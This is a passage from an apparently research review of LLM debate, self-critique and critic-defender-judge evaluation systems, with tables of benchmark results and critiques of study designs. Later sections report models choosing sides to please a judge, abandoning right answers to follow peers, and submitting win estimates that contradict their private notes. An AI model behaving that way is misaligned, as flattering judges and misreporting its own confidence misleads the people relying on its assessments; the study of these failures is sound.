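Tran and Kiela conclude that above 100 tokens the single instance was always either the best method or statistically tied with it, but their own results contain at least one exception. On MuSiQue with 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 44.4% with debate, 41.4% with longer thinking and 41.3% with the plain prompt. Debate's confidence interval (43.0–45.6%) lies entirely above that of longer thinking (38.3–42.1%). Extra reasoning may explain the difference, since debate produced about twice as much visible text as the single instance with the plain prompt. Still, the evidence against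 debate is weaker for this model than the overall conclusion suggests.

### A debate with hardly any arguments

Tran and Kiela's debate is also a poor test of argument. Under the published prompts, each debater outputs only its final answer, so the critic has no reasoning to examine. The critic then outputs only an improved answer, and the judge chooses between two answers. In the paper's main text, critiques reach the judge, but the judge's prompt has no place for them. In the booking example, the critic could not have pointed the judge to the words "both included".

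The experiment is better evidence about the effect of dividing a reasoning budget. A model that has to restart its reasoning in each of several calls makes less progress in any one of them. This limitation would probably also affect a debate with full arguments, but such a debate could give the judge information that bare answers do not.

A separate test is more relevant to whether a misleading history harms a single instance. The main text describes corrupting the context, but the procedure in the appendix corrupts only the reasoning the model has just written. With Qwen3-30B-A3B on MuSiQue, replacing 70% of that reasoning with random tokens reduced the single instance's score from 26.0% to 20.0%, below the 22.5% of the chain of instances. Inserting 30 irrelevant sentences on a similar topic reduced it only to 25.6%.

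The model was thus fairly good at ignoring irrelevant text in its own reasoning. An explanation that defends a mistake could be much harder to ignore, because it bears directly on the answer. Tran and Kiela did not test such explanations, and they did not include debate in this part of the experiment.

The chain and the single instance often succeeded on different questions. Of 1,175 MuSiQue questions with a budget of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 265 correctly both ways, 124 only as a single instance and 72 only as a chain. Always picking the correct answer when either produced one would score 39.2%, against 33.1% for the single instance alone. However, two runs of the single instance might also have succeeded on different questions, so the difference may not come from using separate instances.

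The chain still did not outperform a single instance when the models were stronger. With unlimited thinking on MuSiQue, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.1% as a single instance and 48.9% as a chain. Tran and Kiela did not report a debate with that model.

### Self-critique that decides whether to debate

A self-debate may be useful even if it does not improve the answer. Fan and colleagues use it to decide which questions separate instances should debate. Their prompt always requires an objection, so only the way the model writes the objection can be informative. An uncertain model may hedge more, or give the alternative nearly as much confidence as its own answer.

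Their system, iMAD, works in four steps:

1. One instance answers the question, argues against its answer, makes a final choice and states its confidence.
2. Ordinary software extracts 41 features from the question and the response. They include the question's length, the readability and grammatical complexity of the text, the stated confidence, and counts of words such as "maybe", "definitely" and "however".
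3. A small neural network turns these features into a score *p* between 0 and 1. A high score means that a debate is probably unnecessary, because the answer is right or because a debate would not correct it.
4. If *p* is below 0.7, an affirmative debater, a negative debater and a judge take over for up to five rounds. Otherwise the first answer stands.

The score combines the model's stated confidence, *c*, with the network's own assessment, *ℓ*:

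*p* = σ(*w*<sub>1</sub> log(*c* / (1 − *c*)) + *w*<sub>2</sub>*ℓ* + ε)

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training sets the weights and the constant ε. The training penalises high scores for wrong answers more heavily than low scores for right ones. It also penalises scores that conflict with signs of hesitation in the text, and average scores that differ from the share of right answers.

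Fan and colleagues trained the network on two question sets that they did not use for testing. The training labels record only whether the first answer was right, not whether a debate would have corrected a wrong one, so the method relies on the assumption that hesitant errors are easier to correct than confident ones.

The table gives the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The last three question sets include images.

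| Question set | One plain call | Vote among five calls | Debate every time | iMAD | Tokens per question (plain / debate every time / iMAD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medicine) | 76.6% | 77.3% | 81.9% | 82.0% | 653 / 4,034 / 1,300 |
| MMLU (professional exams) | 86.8% | 88.2% | 89.5% | 89.2% | 764 / 3,348 / 1,010 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.3% | 74.5% | 76.4% | 84.8% | 618 / 3,446 / 1,025 |
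| OKVQA | 88.3% | 89.2% | 89.8% | 90.3% | 1,945 / 7,803 / 2,601 |
| VQA-v2 | 77.5% | 77.6% | 81.0% | 81.3% | 2,245 / 8,796 / 3,489 |
| ScienceQA | 86.0% | 86.2% | 89.4% | 90.8% | 1,720 / 6,777 / 2,893 |

iMAD used between 57% and 70% fewer tokens than debating every question, with about the same accuracy or better. The larger saving of 92% that Fan and colleagues advertise comes from a comparison with a more expensive debate among five instances.

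Skipping debates can raise accuracy because debate sometimes turns right answers wrong. On school mathematics, debating every question corrected a wrong answer in 19.1% of cases but made a right one wrong in 14.0%. iMAD debated about 22% of the questions, which kept 16.2 percentage points of the corrections and avoided 11.3 points of the new errors. A simpler rule that triggered a debate whenever the model's stated confidence fell below 0.8 reached only 72.6% accuracy. On this task, the text of the response seems to have been a better guide to when to debate than the model's stated confidence.

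Fan and colleagues ranked the features by their influence, and hedging and contrast in the self-critique came near the top. This ranking is weak evidence about which parts of the text mattered, because the measured influences were tiny, with typical values of at most 0.00006 on the scale from 0 to 1.

### The missing score for self-critique

iMAD runs a self-debate and a multi-instance debate on the same model and questions, so it could have provided a direct comparison. Unfortunately, Fan and colleagues do not report how accurate the first call was on its own. One table claims to compare single-instance prompts with and without self-critique, but its figures for self-critique are identical to those for the whole system, debates included. What the table probably shows is that iMAD works better with the self-critique than without it, by 86.4% to 83.6% on average.

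Some of the token counts suggest that self-critique may have done more than trigger debates. With Qwen 3.0 on medical questions, a plain call scored 80.3% using 1,030 tokens per question, while iMAD scored 83.8% using 1,551. If debates produced the whole gain, they must have occurred on at least 3.5% of the questions. The extra 521 tokens per question would then average fewer than 15,000 per debate, but the average debate used 178,063.

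The triggered debates may have been unusually short, or the token counts may be incomplete. Incomplete counts seem likely, because on school mathematics with Gemini, iMAD and the plain call both averaged 203 output tokens, even though iMAD added a critique to every response and a debate to about a fifth of them. A third possibility is that the self-critique corrected many answers by itself, which would favour single-instance self-debate. The published results don't show which explanation is correct.

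### A model trained to debate itself

In *Mixture of Debaters*, Liang, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained self-debate into each of two models that handle text and images, LLaVA-v1.6-13B and Qwen2.5VL-3B. They left the original weights unchanged and added small trainable components, called experts, and two routers that choose which experts to use as the model processes text.

The training data came from sampling several answers to each question and sorting them into right and wrong. Each training prompt contained the question, some of these answers and an instruction to review the responses "from other assistants". The desired output was always a correct answer. Some examples taught the model to abandon a mistake, and others taught it to keep a correct answer despite misleading ones. Adding the first kind to examples that were correct throughout raised the score on MMMU, a set of college-level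 questions with images, from 36.6% to 37.5%. Adding the second kind raised it to 37.9%.

When the trained model debates itself, it first answers the question. In the next round it receives the question again, together with its own earlier answer labelled as another assistant's. The published algorithm builds a new context for each round, so the method is closer to fresh-context review than to a debate in one conversation, although it is described as self-debate within a single model. It also moves the model's answer out of the model's own turn and into the user's message, the same change that Tsui found effective.

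Liang, Gong and colleagues compared this with two methods that used the original models. In one, the model criticised and revised its own answer. In the other, two separate instances debated and a third judged. The table gives the results for six question sets, of which only MMLU is purely text.

| Question set | LLaVA: self-correction | LLaVA: three instances | LLaVA: trained, two rounds | Qwen: self-correction | Qwen: three instances | Qwen: trained, two rounds |
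|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 56.1% | 56.0% | 56.4% | 63.7% | 63.2% | 63.7% |
| ScienceQA, validation | 71.0% | 71.2% | 72.1% | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.9% |
| ScienceQA, test | 74.2% | 74.3% | 75.2% | 81.6% | 81.6% | 81.7% |
| MMMU | 35.7% | 36.2% | 38.4% | 48.5% | 48.3% | 49.5% |
| MMStar | 41.8% | 42.8% | 44.4% | 56.6% | 56.7% | 57.5% |
| POPE | 86.9% | 87.3% | 87.7% | 86.9% | 86.1% | 84.2% |

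The first two columns for each model are the most useful for judging the effect of isolation, because neither method involved the new training. Three instances beat self-correction on five of the six sets with LLaVA, but on only two with Qwen. Most of the differences were well under a point. LLaVA's gain from three instances on MMMU was about five of the 900 questions. The two methods also used different prompts and amounts of computation, so these small gaps could have several causes.

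The trained LLaVA model beat three instances on every set, but it had much of its lead before any debate. On MMMU it scored 37.9% in a single round, and the second round added only 0.6 points. The second round raised LLaVA's scores on all six sets, but it raised Qwen's on three and lowered them on three, including a drop of 1.7 points on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in an image. The unmodified Qwen model scored 53.1% on MMMU, higher than every modified version.

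The claim that the experts represent different debating perspectives also needs better support. On the ScienceQA test, one router chose each of its eight experts between 12.2% and 12.7% of the time, close to the 12.5% of an exactly even split. This is unsurprising because the training encourages balanced use, but it provides little evidence that one expert acts as a critic and another as a defender.

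### Arguments inside a reasoning model

Asking a model to debate may be partly redundant if it already reasons before it answers. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) proposes that such models learn to imitate a conversation between several perspectives. It studies models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, which were trained by reinforcement learning to write long chains of reasoning.

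The paper also reports that conversational behaviour increased during training when researchers rewarded base models only for correct reasoning. Models first trained on conversational examples then improved faster than models first trained on monologues. This suggests that dialogue is a useful form for reasoning, at least while a model is learning.

If the proposal is right, the comparisons with a single instance are harder to interpret. Tran and Kiela didn't tell their single instance to debate, but several of their models were reasoning models, which may have raised and answered objections anyway. Their result could then mean that one internal argument with a full budget beats several shorter attempts in separate calls. A plain prompt to an older model such as LLaVA is a different kind of baseline.

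An internal dialogue, like any self-debate, does not provide independent judgements. A sentence that begins "But wait" may introduce a real check or merely imitate one. The training experiments do not compare an internal dialogue with separate instances, so they cannot show which is better at finding errors.

### The comparison that no experiment makes

None of these experiments changes only what each role can read while keeping the model, role prompts and budget fixed. The table shows which of these conditions each one fails to meet.

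| Experiment | Same model | Same role prompts | Same budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Kiela | Yes | No, the single instance does not debate | Same limit, but often different use |
| Fan and colleagues | Yes | No, self-critique and debate use different prompts | No |
| Liang, Gong and colleagues, trained model | No, only the self-debating model has the new training | No | No |
| Liang, Gong and colleagues, self-correction and three instances | Yes | No | No |

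A suitable experiment would be fairly easy to run. One model would write a critique, a defence and a verdict on the same pieces of work, with fixed instructions and a fixed number of tokens for each role. In the first condition, it would write all three as turns in one conversation. In the second, separate calls would receive exactly the same text, but in the user's message. In the third, separate calls would receive only the work, the request and the arguments addressed to them, without the private reasoning behind them.

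Comparing the first two conditions would measure the effect of presenting the earlier text as the model's own, and comparing the second and third would measure the effect of withholding text. The work being judged should include some pieces with known errors and some without, because otherwise a judge that only became harsher would appear to improve. It should also include pieces the model has just written and pieces by other authors, because the evidence on self-attribution bias suggests that isolation matters more for the model's own work.

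## Studies of what debating instances do when they disagree

Once separate instances read one another's responses, the accuracy of the final vote doesn't show how each instance changed its answer. One may have corrected a mistake while another gave up a right answer or joined the majority without seeing a new argument. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 track these individual changes. Most use small or older models and questions with a single correct answer, so they are better evidence of how instances respond to disagreement than of how well a debate would judge an essay.

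### Right answers lost and mistakes corrected

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, put GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B into groups of three. Each instance first answered alone. In two further rounds, it read its own last answer and the other two instances' answers, with their reasoning, and then answered again. The table compares a vote on the first answers with a vote after the debate for eight of the ten groups. Each figure averages five samples of 100 questions, with standard errors of up to about 4 points.

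| Group | Commonsense questions | Academic questions (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Three Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| Three Mistral | 44.4% → 39.4% | 33.6% → 24.4% | 43.6% → 46.4% |
| Two GPT, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| One GPT, two Llama | 66.2% → 64.4% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 92.8% |
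| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4% → 46.8% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 61.0% → 64.8% |
| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

Debate lowered accuracy for all ten groups on commonsense questions, for seven on academic questions and for four on school mathematics. Many of the changes are small enough to be noise, but the losses of 7 to 12 points in groups of Llama and Mistral probably aren't. Accuracy for three copies of GPT-4o-mini, the strongest of the three models, changed by less than a point on every task.

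Some of the figures may reflect the scoring as well as the debate. Three Mistral instances finished at 24.4% on four-option questions, which is about what guessing would give, but a program that failed to read some of their answers could produce the same score. When three instances give three different answers, the result also depends on how the software breaks the tie. The group with one of each model gained 5.6 points on academic questions, and part of that gain could come from having fewer ties after the debate.

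Wynn and colleagues then sorted the answers by whether they were right before and after each round. Most instances that were wrong before a round were still wrong after it. More answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

This explains why accuracy fell, but it doesn't show that instances are easier to talk out of a right answer than a wrong one. A group that starts out mostly right, like Bertalanič and Fortuna's Qwen teams, has more right answers to lose than mistakes to correct.

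### Being outvoted as evidence

An instance in these groups was most likely to abandon a right answer when neither of the others shared it. Wynn and colleagues interpret this as a sign of social influence. They also told the instances that they would receive a payoff of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, hoping to make them value correctness over agreement. This prompt did not clearly reduce the loss of right answers, and in many cases increased it.

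However, a sensible reader would also change its mind more often when outvoted. Suppose that three instances answer a yes-or-no question, and each is independently right 70% of the time. If the other two both disagree with the first, the chance that the first is right is

(0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7) = 30%

It should therefore switch, although in 30% of these cases it will give up a right answer. If the other two always make the same mistakes, their two votes count as one and the chance that they are right is 50%, so the instance has no reason to switch. Copies of one model fall between these cases. A count of abandoned answers can't by itself distinguish conformity from a reasonable use of the evidence.

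*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) looked more closely at majorities, using logic puzzles. The instances have to work out each player's role from the players' statements. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and a spy may do either. Each instance first assigns all the roles alone. The instances then discuss one player at a time, and each decides whether to change the role it assigned. A majority vote settles each role, and a supervisor model such as GPT-5 breaks ties.

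An instance that began a round in a correct majority was still correct at the end of the round more than 97% of the time. In an incorrect majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash switched to the correct role in 34.4% of cases and GPT-5-mini in 30.0%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on one of its teams, did so in only 3.6%. Wrong majorities were therefore hard to overturn, especially for weak models. These rates probably understate how receptive the instances were, because some wrong majorities will have included the whole team, leaving no instance to argue for the correct role.

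Instances in the minority kept a right answer more often than they gave up a wrong one. This is some evidence against pure conformity, since an instance that always followed the majority would give up right and wrong answers alike.

### Starting strength and initial disagreement

Wu and colleagues also fitted a regression to 745 debates to find which conditions were associated with higher final accuracy, measured as the share of roles the team got right. With the other measured factors held equal, a team that started 10 percentage points more accurate finished about 6 points more accurate. A team whose opening answers had no clear majority finished 8.5 points more accurate than one that started with a majority.

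The second result supports the idea that initial diversity helps, but the supervisor, GPT-5, may explain part of it. Teams without an early majority were less likely to agree later, so GPT-5 may have settled more of their roles. Adding a fourth member was associated with a gain of 6.6 points, but Wu and colleagues added the strongest model, so the gain can't be attributed to team size alone. Going through the players twice made no significant difference, and neither did showing the instances one another's confidence.

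Unlike in the experiments by Wynn and colleagues, accuracy rose sharply. The table counts a puzzle as solved only if every role is right.

| Players in the puzzle | Vote before debate | Vote after debate | Average instance before | Average instance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.3% | 69.3% | 35.3% | 77.1% |
| 6 | 6.0% | 46.7% | 27.1% | 55.6% |
| 8 | 3.3% | 36.0% | 22.7% | 44.9% |

The supervisor cannot have caused the gains of 22 to 42 points for individual instances, but extra reasoning might have. The debate takes an instance through the puzzle one player at a time, which is a good way to solve it even alone. No condition had instances go through the players alone, so the gain from hearing other arguments is unknown.

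Even after the debate, the vote was less accurate than the average instance, most likely because two weaker models sometimes outvoted a strong one. A team's best member scores at least as well as the average, so its final answer would have been more accurate than the vote. Wu and colleagues similarly conclude that the strongest reasoner's ability limits what a team can achieve, and that diversity adds only a modest gain.

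### Removing the labels from the answers

A more direct test of conformity keeps the answers and arguments the same and changes only the information about who gave them. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, ran debates among five copies of a model, with each copy reading one peer. They looked only at cases in which an instance and its peer had given different answers, and measured two probabilities:

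conformity = P(new answer = peer's previous answer | the previous answers differed)

obstinacy = P(new answer = own previous answer | the previous answers differed)

The gap Δ is conformity minus obstinacy. A positive gap means that instances adopt the peer's answer more often than they keep their own. Choi and colleagues explain the gap by adding weights to the counting model from *Debate or Vote*, their earlier paper:

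Δ = [(α<sub>peer</sub> − α<sub>own</sub>) + (*w*<sub>peer</sub> − *w*<sub>own</sub>)] / *Z*

Here α is the evidence the instance already had for each answer, *w* is the extra weight it gives an answer because of whose it is, and *Z* is the total count after the update. The first difference concerns an answer's content, and the second concerns whose answer it is.

When the debaters are copies of one model, the content term should average zero, because both answers come from the same underlying beliefs and neither has better support on average. Copies that judged only the content would therefore adopt the peer's answer about as often as they kept their own. Any large gap between the two rates must come from the labels or something else in the prompt.

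The ordinary prompt shows the instance its previous answer as "your most recent opinion" and then lists the other agents' opinions. The anonymised prompt presents all the answers, including the instance's own, as numbered opinions from agents, in random order. The question, the answers and their reasoning stay the same.

The largest gap was for Qwen2.5-32B on the professional medicine questions from MMLU. With labels, the model adopted the peer's answer 80.0% of the time and kept its own 19.2% of the time, a gap of 60.8 percentage points. Without labels, it adopted the peer's answer 51.2% of the time and kept its own 48.8% of the time, which reduced the gap to 2.4 points. Results for other models and for school mathematics varied more.

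| Model | Medicine: gap with labels | Medicine: gap without | School mathematics: gap with labels | School mathematics: gap without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.608 | 0.024 | 0.036 | −0.054 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.435 | 0.027 | 0.124 | −0.096 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.236 | 0.036 | 0.190 | 0.111 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.151 | −0.157 | 0.169 | 0.089 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.082 | −0.067 | −0.302 | −0.157 |

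Across five models and four sets of questions, identity labels made instances more likely to side with the peer in 18 of 20 cases, and both exceptions were Mistral. Anonymising the answers did not always remove the bias. On the medical questions, Llama went from favouring the peer's answer to favouring its own by the same amount once the answers were anonymised.

The instructions may account for part of the effect. Both prompts end by telling the instance to consider "these agents' opinions" and give an updated response. The phrase most naturally refers to the peer alone in the labelled prompt, but it covers both answers in the anonymised one. An instance given the labelled prompt may therefore have moved towards the peer because the prompt seemed to ask for that. Testing a labelled prompt that asks for an even-handed comparison would show how much of the gap comes from the wording.

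The effect is the opposite of self-attribution bias, in which models rate their own work too highly. It fits better with Kumaran and colleagues' finding that models overreact to an adviser who disagrees. Whether a model keeps its own answer too often or drops it too easily seems to depend on how the prompt presents the disagreement.

### What anonymising improves

Reducing conformity would be harmful if it stopped instances from learning from peers who were right. For Qwen2.5-32B on medicine, anonymising cut the rate at which correct instances switched to a wrong peer's answer by 64.3% in relative terms, and the rate at which mistaken instances switched to a correct peer's answer by 14.9%. The pattern was similar in most other cases, so the labels had caused more harmful changes than useful ones.

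But overall accuracy stayed about the same. Choi and colleagues argue that their model predicts this, because removing a label adds no new evidence about the question. Disagreements may also have been too rare for handling them better to change overall accuracy much. Anonymising can still be useful if a designer wants to treat the remaining disagreement as a warning, since instances that conform less leave more of it visible.

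They also looked at five cases in which Llama kept a correct answer with labels but abandoned it without them. In four, it gave its peer's flawed argument as much weight as its own sound one. Removing labels thus makes an instance rely more on an argument's content, but doesn't make it better at telling sound arguments from flawed ones.

Choi and colleagues found that the bias grew from the first round of debate to the second. They write in the main text that the bias can also compound as peers are added, but in the appendix they report a smaller measured bias for Qwen2.5-7B with four disagreeing peers than with one.

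Answers are easy to anonymise when software builds a new prompt for every round. In a single continuing conversation, the model's earlier answer appears in the model's own turn, which identifies its source even without a label. Designs with separate contexts can therefore hide who said what, but many don't. For example, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) includes a prompt for follow-up rounds that asks each agent to compare its "previous answer" with those of "the other agents".

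### Critics with orders to object

In these experiments, nobody told the instances to disagree. A critic in a courtroom-style evaluation is told to, and will usually find something to criticize in sound work as well as faulty work. Its objections are informative only if they are more frequent, more serious or more specific when the work has a real fault.

Suppose that 20% of submissions have a serious fault, and that a critic calls something serious in 90% of the faulty ones and 60% of the sound ones. After such an objection, the chance of a fault is

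(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 27%

This is only a little above the original 20%.

An experimenter could measure this by giving the critic faulty pieces and corrected versions of them. Song's reviews come fairly close, but every piece contained planted errors, so the results don't show how many problems the reviewer would have reported in sound work.

In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model's confidence while writing an argument indicates the argument's quality. One GPT-4o-mini instance, the constructor, argued for a score range for a student essay, and another, the auditor, challenged the argument. To measure confidence, the researchers recorded the log-probability of each token, log *p*(token | preceding text), which is higher when the token is more predictable to the model. GPT-5-mini then rated the quality of each argument.

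Confidence and rated quality had an average correlation of 0.335 for the constructor and 0.177 for the auditor, so an objection written with high confidence was only slightly more likely to be a good one. Confidence also helped detect severe failures, such as invented evidence, with an AUROC of 0.804 for the constructor and 0.634 for the auditor.

Both correlations are probably too high, because Keramati and colleagues tried many ways of summarizing confidence and reported the strongest results. The experiment also did not check objections against known faults in the essays. An LLM judged the quality of the arguments, and it could have rated a well-written objection highly even if the essay had no fault to object to. The result is a reason not to use log-probabilities to filter a critic's objections, but it does not show how often those objections are wrong.

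### Arguing against one's own view

A critic may also have to attack work that it would have approved. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) measured debaters' opinions before assigning them sides. They put 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions to o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, five times each, and took each model's most common answer as its view. They kept the 145 questions on which all four models answered consistently when the wording changed. The models then debated one another, arguing both for and against their own views, with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, as the judge.

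Debaters persuaded the judge more often when they argued for the view they had given beforehand. But when GPT-5 compared the arguments directly, it rated arguments against the debater's own view as better, especially for clarity and relevance. Carro and colleagues call this paradoxical. A judge that scores how well an argument is written may therefore favor a different side from one that decides who won.

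The judge's own opinions could also explain the first result. Language models share many moral views, so a debater that argues for its own view may often be arguing for the judge's view too. The judge had instructions to be objective, but those don't remove its opinions. The experiment also can't show whether debaters are more persuasive when they are right, because the questions have no agreed answers.

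If the result carries over to evaluation, assigned debates will lean towards the model's initial judgement of the work. That is useful when the initial judgement is accurate, but a designer can get it with less computation by asking each instance for a verdict before assigning roles. Those verdicts would also meet the requirement that instances form their judgements before seeing one another's.

Letting debaters choose their own side does not guarantee sincere disagreement. Carro and colleagues gave each model a description of a judge whose opinions conflicted with the model's own, then asked it to choose a side to defend. Models tended to choose the side the judge would favor.

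The judge also favoured the second debater when that debater could read the first one's argument before replying in the same round. In a protocol that runs from critic to defender to judge, this would help the defender. A designer can avoid this by having both sides write at the same time, though the exchange is then less direct.

### Confidence against an identical opponent

Debaters also become more certain of winning as a debate goes on. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran three-round debates on six policy motions with ten models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. After each speech, the debater rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. Some debates were between separate instances of the same model, which Prasad and Nguyen call self-debate.

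| Setting | Average first estimate | Average final estimate | Debates in which both sides ended at 75% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Copies of one model | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Copies told that each has a 50% chance | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Copies that can see each other's estimates | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

Only one side can win, so the two sides' true chances of winning must add up to 100% and average 50%, even if the motion favours one side. The debaters were therefore overconfident from the start, and hearing the opposing case made them more so.

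The timing of the estimates may have contributed to the rise. Each debater gave its estimate after writing its own speech for the round but before reading the opponent's, so it had seen one more speech for its own side than against it. A well-calibrated debater would allow for this. When prompted to consider why the opponent might win, debaters raised their estimates by only 3.1 points, from 67.0% to 70.1%.

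These are estimates of winning a debate, not of being right. A debater with a weak case may still give a high estimate if it rates its own debating skill highly. Still, Prasad and Nguyen give good reason to ignore a critic's or defender's stated confidence when weighing its case, especially late in a debate. They also show that the same kind of model that readily adopts a peer's answer in a cooperative exchange can become more confident when its role is to win.

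### Reasons that a transcript cannot reveal

An instance that changes its answer for good reasons has to respond to the merits of an argument. A transcript can sometimes show that it did not. *When Identity Skews Debate* gives an example in which a Llama instance had to explain why an infant on cow's-milk formula still had diarrhoea after a bowel infection. It correctly chose a temporary lactase deficiency. Its peer argued that lactose was the problem, which supports that answer, but then chose fructose intolerance.

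With the labels in place, the first instance worked through the question again and reached its original answer. It then mentioned the peer's point about lactose and switched to fructose intolerance. Nothing in either argument supported the change. In the anonymised version, an instance read the same two opinions, judged that the first explanation fit better and kept the right answer.

Most changes are harder to interpret, because the instance writes a plausible explanation for its new answer. That explanation may describe what changed the answer or may be a justification produced afterwards. Keramati and colleagues caution that neither the written reasoning nor the token probabilities necessarily reflect the computation behind an answer. In debates between copies of one model, Prasad and Nguyen found that when a debater's private notes included a numerical estimate of its chances, the estimate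 it then submitted did not match the notes 17.6% of the time.

Having another LLM read the transcript doesn't fully solve the problem. Wu and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 to rate the soundness of arguments in their puzzle debates, and counted an instance as rational if it followed highly rated ones. Rational instances ended with the right role more than 90% of the time, compared with less than 55% for irrational ones, though Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was an exception. But DeepSeek-R1 may have rated arguments highly because it could see that their conclusions were correct. That would make the finding partly circular, since instances that adopt correct conclusions end up with correct answers.

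Experiments that change the input are better evidence of why an instance behaves as it does than the instance's own explanation. Choi and colleagues could attribute a change in behaviour to the prompt because the answers and arguments stayed the same. A similar experiment could keep the peer's answer and its label but remove the argument or replace it with a faulty one. If the instance switched just as often, the argument could not have been what persuaded it.

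## Tests of critic, defender and judge systems as evaluators

Most experiments on debate use questions with a single correct answer, but developers of evaluation systems test how well the system evaluates work, usually by comparing its scores with human ratings. Close agreement shows that the system as a whole works. To show that separate contexts improve agreement, an experimenter would also have to test one model playing all the roles in a single context.

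### A courtroom for scoring text

*CourtEval* (Kumar, Nargund and Sridhar, 2025) divides the scoring of a text among three instances. The Grader scores the text on one quality, such as coherence, and explains the score. The Critic is told to challenge the score "as thoroughly as possible", and the Defender is told to find fault with the Critic's feedback. The Grader then reads both responses and scores the text again. The cycle can repeat. A fourth instance, the Controller, carries every message between the others.

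It is not entirely clear what the Defender reads. In the written description, it responds to the Critic's arguments, but in the pseudocode it receives only the task and the score, at the same time as the Critic. The Defender's prompt and the published examples fit the written description.

Kumar and colleagues also don't say whether the contexts are isolated. Sending messages through a Controller would make isolation possible, but they describe the system as a multi-turn conversation. The Grader may therefore still have its first score in context when it gives the second. Kumaran and colleagues found that models were less likely to change their answers when an earlier answer was visible, so isolation could affect the result.

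In two examples, the Grader, Critic and Defender discuss the coherence of summaries of a news story about a footballer's new contract. Human raters gave each summary 2, and the Grader first gave each 3. In one example, the Critic proposed 1, the Defender proposed 2 as a compromise, and the Grader chose 2. In the other, the Critic proposed 2, the Defender argued for keeping 3, and the Grader chose 2.

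In both examples the first score was too high, so a critic that always asked for a lower score would have looked helpful. Kumar and colleagues do not report how often the exchange turned a good score into a bad one. All three recurring types of mistake they found in fluency scores involved excessive harshness, for example towards small grammatical slips or informal phrases. A critic told to object would be expected to make such mistakes, but a plain judge might make them too.

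### How much the critic and the defender add

Kumar and colleagues used two collections of human ratings. SummEval contains 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles, and Topical-Chat contains 360 conversational replies. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between the system's scores and the human ratings, averaged over four qualities. The correlation is 1 if both put the texts in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Marking every text one point too low would not change the correlation, so this measure cannot detect general harshness.

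The single judge is G-Eval, which reasons step by step before scoring. The middle system is DEBATE, an earlier design with a scorer and a devil's advocate but no defender.

| Model in every role | SummEval: one judge | SummEval: scorer and critic | SummEval: CourtEval | Topical-Chat: one judge | Topical-Chat: scorer and critic | Topical-Chat: CourtEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.517 | 0.592 | 0.621 | 0.622 | 0.685 | 0.736 |
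| GPT-3.5 | 0.394 | 0.463 | 0.492 | 0.414 | 0.497 | 0.532 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.342 | 0.421 | 0.452 | 0.380 | 0.469 | 0.507 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.290 | 0.424 | 0.446 | 0.322 | 0.444 | 0.454 |

CourtEval scored highest in every row, but a system with only a scorer and a critic achieved 55% to 92% of its lead over a single judge. This comparison is only a rough guide to the defender's value, because the two systems also differ in prompts and procedures. Kumar and colleagues did not test CourtEval with a role removed or with all its roles merged into one prompt.

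None of the baselines used self-critique or repeated verdicts from one judge. CourtEval takes about 12 times as long as a single judge when it runs for four rounds, so extra computation could explain part of the gain. The results therefore support the whole procedure over one plain judge but don't show that separate contexts caused the gain.

CourtEval's reported gains over DEBATE are also oddly regular. With Gemini Pro on Topical-Chat, all eight of its correlations for individual qualities are exactly 0.010 higher than DEBATE's. With GPT-4o on SummEval, all eight are between 4.8% and 5.0% higher. Separately measured differences would normally vary more, and the paper does not explain the regularity. The size of CourtEval's advantage is uncertain until somebody reproduces the results.

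ChatEval, a related system from 2023, gives several instances distinct personas and has them discuss a text before they score it. In Kumar and colleagues' test with GPT-4o, it scored 0.524 on SummEval, barely above the single judge. They attribute the small gain to conformity, in which one instance gives a convincing reason for a wrong score and another agrees with it.

### Advocates and a jury

Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi (2024), in *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)*, also used a courtroom format, but to choose the better of two answers. Advocates argue for their assigned answer, whatever its merits. A judge scores their arguments on criteria such as accuracy and depth. Five jurors, each with a persona such as a retired ethics professor or a technology entrepreneur, then read the transcript and vote.

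The debate has two versions. In the one-round version, three advocates for each answer write their arguments in parallel, and the system merges each side's arguments into one defence. In the multi-round version, each answer has one advocate, who reads the judge's latest feedback and the opponent's last argument before arguing again.

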